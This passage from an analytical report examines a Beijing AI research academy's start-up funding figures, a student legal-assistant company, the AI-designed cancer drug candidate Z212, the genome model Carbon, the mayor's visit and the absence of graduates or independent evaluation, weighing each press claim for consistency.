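The lowest June figure, "over 300 million" yuan, is hard to reconcile with other figures in the same article. 北京青年报 also reported that Shendu Jizhi, Chen Kai's robotics company, had raised 300 million yuan in three rounds, and that Xinzhu Shidai (新烛时代), Wang Yue's nuclear fusion company, had raised 100 million. Those two amounts total 400 million, which would be an odd sum to describe as "over 300 million". The newspaper may have used an older total, mistaken Shendu Jizhi's total for everyone's, or left out money that a company raised before the two bodies began to support it.

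新京报 does not define its 800 million figure. It could include other companies, such as Kaiwuji (开物纪), which uses AI to develop new materials. It could also include money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

Valuations, the prices that investors and founders agree for whole companies when they make a deal, rose even more than the money raised. A valuation "before investment" leaves out the new money and one "after investment" includes it, so putting both figures on the same basis would make the increase slightly larger. Each pair of figures is still plausible by itself, because the money invested equalled about a fifth of the companies' combined value in January and about an eighth in June, which are ordinary proportions for young companies. One or two large deals in the spring could explain most of the rise.

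新京报 reported about 20 projects in incubation and 北京青年报 more than 100, probably because they counted different things. 北京青年报 included attempts to put research results to use as well as start-ups, while 新京报 may have counted only teams close to forming a company. 北京青年报 also counted the 11 student projects among the 120 research projects, while 新京报 counted them among those in incubation. Some projects could be on both lists, though it would be surprising if all 11 were.

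Investment can be a rough outside test, since investors lose money if they choose badly. But it is unknown how much of the total came from the Academy's own venture fund.

The student company with the most published detail is Jia Zuolong's, which makes a legal assistant. Nearly all the detail comes from Jia. In June 2026 he told 新京报 that lawyers used 82 percent of the assistant's documents as written, that it had helped to win two cases, and that it had users in 28 provinces. By November he was making a more modest claim about the provinces, telling 张滢 that people in all 28 had signed up to try the test version in April.

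The full product came out in July and passed 1,000 active users in a little over two months. Jia said its customers included six of China's eight "red circle" law firms, the country's most prestigious, along with 23 smaller specialist firms, 21 universities and the legal departments of four listed companies. That is roughly 20 users per organisation, which looks more like individual lawyers and students trying the product than whole firms adopting it. The company had its first income by June, but Jia did not say how much. In November he still hoped to win a project worth a million yuan before the end of the year.

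### Z212, a cancer drug candidate

Z212 is a candidate drug for cancer immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack tumours. Yu Feng, a researcher in AI and the natural sciences, led the team that developed it. According to Deep News, the team used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to analyse data and to find and validate a target, the molecule in the body on which a drug acts. In mice, Z212 suppressed tumours by 83.7 percent and did better than "mainstream products".

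The Z stands for Zhongguancun and 212 for 12 February 2025, the Lantern Festival, when the team identified the target. Deep News also reports that the team developed the drug that day, which must be a mistake, because researchers need a target before they can design a drug for it. The directory labindex lists an announcement of the design platform on 15 June 2025. It also lists Z212 as a preclinical candidate, a molecule that developers have chosen for the safety studies that come before human trials.

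How much time the AI saved is unclear. Yu's team took six months, while the traditional process takes a year according to Deep News, or "years" according to labindex. Both estimates must cover only the early design work, since a new cancer drug commonly takes a decade or more to reach patients. Neither source describes a conventional team working on the same target, so the comparison is with a general estimate.

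Researchers usually calculate tumour suppression by comparing treated animals with an untreated or dummy-treated group. The figure of 83.7 percent does not mean that tumours shrank by that much, or that 83.7 percent of the mice recovered. *GM-CSF Armed Oncolytic Adenovirus Enhances T-Cell Infiltration*, a study of an unrelated cancer treatment, describes one such comparison. The researchers put tumour cells under the skin of mice, waited until the tumours reached about 50 to 100 cubic millimetres, and divided the mice at random into two groups. They injected one group with the treatment and the other with a salt solution, then compared how much the tumours grew over ten days.

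If the untreated tumours grew by 1,000 cubic millimetres, from 100 to 1,100, a suppression rate of 83.7 percent under that method would mean that the treated tumours grew by 163, from 100 to 263. They would be much smaller than the untreated tumours but more than twice their original size. Other researchers compare only the final sizes, in which case the same rate would mean that the treated tumours measured about 179 cubic millimetres. It is unknown which method Yu's team used.

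No scientific paper on Z212 has come to light, and the published accounts leave out most of what a specialist would need to judge the result:

- the type of cancer and the breed of mouse
- the number of mice, the dose and the length of treatment
- what the control group received
- the names and doses of the "mainstream products"

The choice of mouse matters especially for immunotherapy. Mice that carry human tumours usually lack a normal immune system, because a healthy one would reject the tumour. Mice with a healthy immune system can carry mouse tumours, but their immune cells differ from human ones. A drug can therefore do well in one kind of mouse and poorly in the other. The choice of mouse also affects the comparison with existing drugs, because a drug designed for human molecules may work badly in mice and make a new competitor look better than it is.

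The mouse result is a reasonable basis for further tests, but even a well-run mouse experiment would not show that Z212 is safe for people, what dose they would need, or whether it would help them live longer. Many cancer drugs that work in mice later fail in human trials. Neither Deep News nor labindex mentions any test of Z212 in people.

### Carbon and other research

Li Qiuyi (李秋熠), a researcher at the Academy, developed the genome model Carbon with his team and Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models. They presented it at the World Digital Education Conference in 2026, after a little over a year of work. Li had previously built a DNA model at a technology company, but the American model Evo 2 came out a few days after he published his paper, and hardly anyone noticed his model. He told 张滢 that the Academy gave him computing power, a team and permission to fail.

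Li said that Carbon's two versions, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, match versions of Evo 2 with 7 billion and 20 billion. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model with fewer of them usually takes less computing power to run. He also said that Carbon uses computing power 275 times as efficiently. Its smaller size would explain only a factor of about two and a half, so the remaining factor of about 110 would have to come from the model's design or from how the team measured efficiency. Li named no tests in the article. His team announced that Carbon would be open source, which should let outsiders check his claims by testing the model, something they cannot do with Z212.

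Shi Zhenghang (侍正航), then in his first year at Peking University's affiliated high school, also contributed to Carbon. He finished an introductory task in less than a week, and Li moved him to the part of the model that identifies genes. Li said that Shi rewrote the algorithm for one of its basic modules and that his version beat every existing design the team knew of.

The sources describe other projects only briefly. Deep News mentions a "super software intelligence" project, which treats a model as software. It also mentions a social simulator with a billion AI agents that runs thousands of inferences, or model calculations, per second. At 5,000 a second, giving each agent one turn would take more than two days. Unless the translation has garbled the numbers, the simulator must therefore leave most agents idle at any moment or run them by simpler rules. labindex also lists MegaDFT, which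 extends a standard method of calculating the behaviour of electrons to systems of 100,000 atoms, and RLinf, open-source software for training robots by trial and error.

### The mayor's visit and the research programme

Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, heard about Carbon and the super software project when he visited on 17 July 2026. According to Beijing Daily, he praised the progress and asked the two bodies to concentrate on AI for science, which he said could change the underlying logic of basic research. He wanted them to bring their research topics together more systematically and build shared technical platforms with partner universities, other new-type research institutions and leading companies. He also asked for more student training in industrial work and project management.

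Carbon, Z212 and the work on batteries and fusion already fit this priority. The robotics company and the legal assistant fit it less well, although the robotics company had raised more money than any other named start-up. Yin inspected the company's robots later the same morning, so he probably did not want the two bodies to drop such work. The newspaper reported no targets or deadlines, so it is unclear how much the research programme will change.

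张滢, Deep News, Beijing Daily and labindex do not mention AI safety or alignment among the research areas they describe. They name only about ten of the 120 projects, so the two bodies may well have safety projects that the press has not covered. Safety may also be less of a priority at the two bodies because Beijing-AISI exists. Carbon, a model that writes genome sequences, might help somebody design a dangerous virus. 张滢 does not report whether the team tested for this risk or removed any data from Carbon's training set.

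### Graduates and outside evaluation

The press accounts mention no graduates. The first class started its third year in September 2026, and a Chinese doctorate usually takes at least three or four years, so the first sizeable group should finish in 2027 or 2028. Until then there can be little evidence on whether the students complete good theses, what jobs they find, or how many stay in China, as Liu Tie-Yan hopes they will.

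The press accounts also cite no independent evaluation of the Academy or the Institute. The mayor's praise is not independent, because his city helped to found the Academy and supports both bodies. A competition result comes somewhat closer to an independent evaluation. labindex credits the two bodies with winning SeePhys, a physics challenge at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Both models are now well out of date, and the contest tested one AI system's skill at physics problems, which has little bearing on how well the Academy trains its students.
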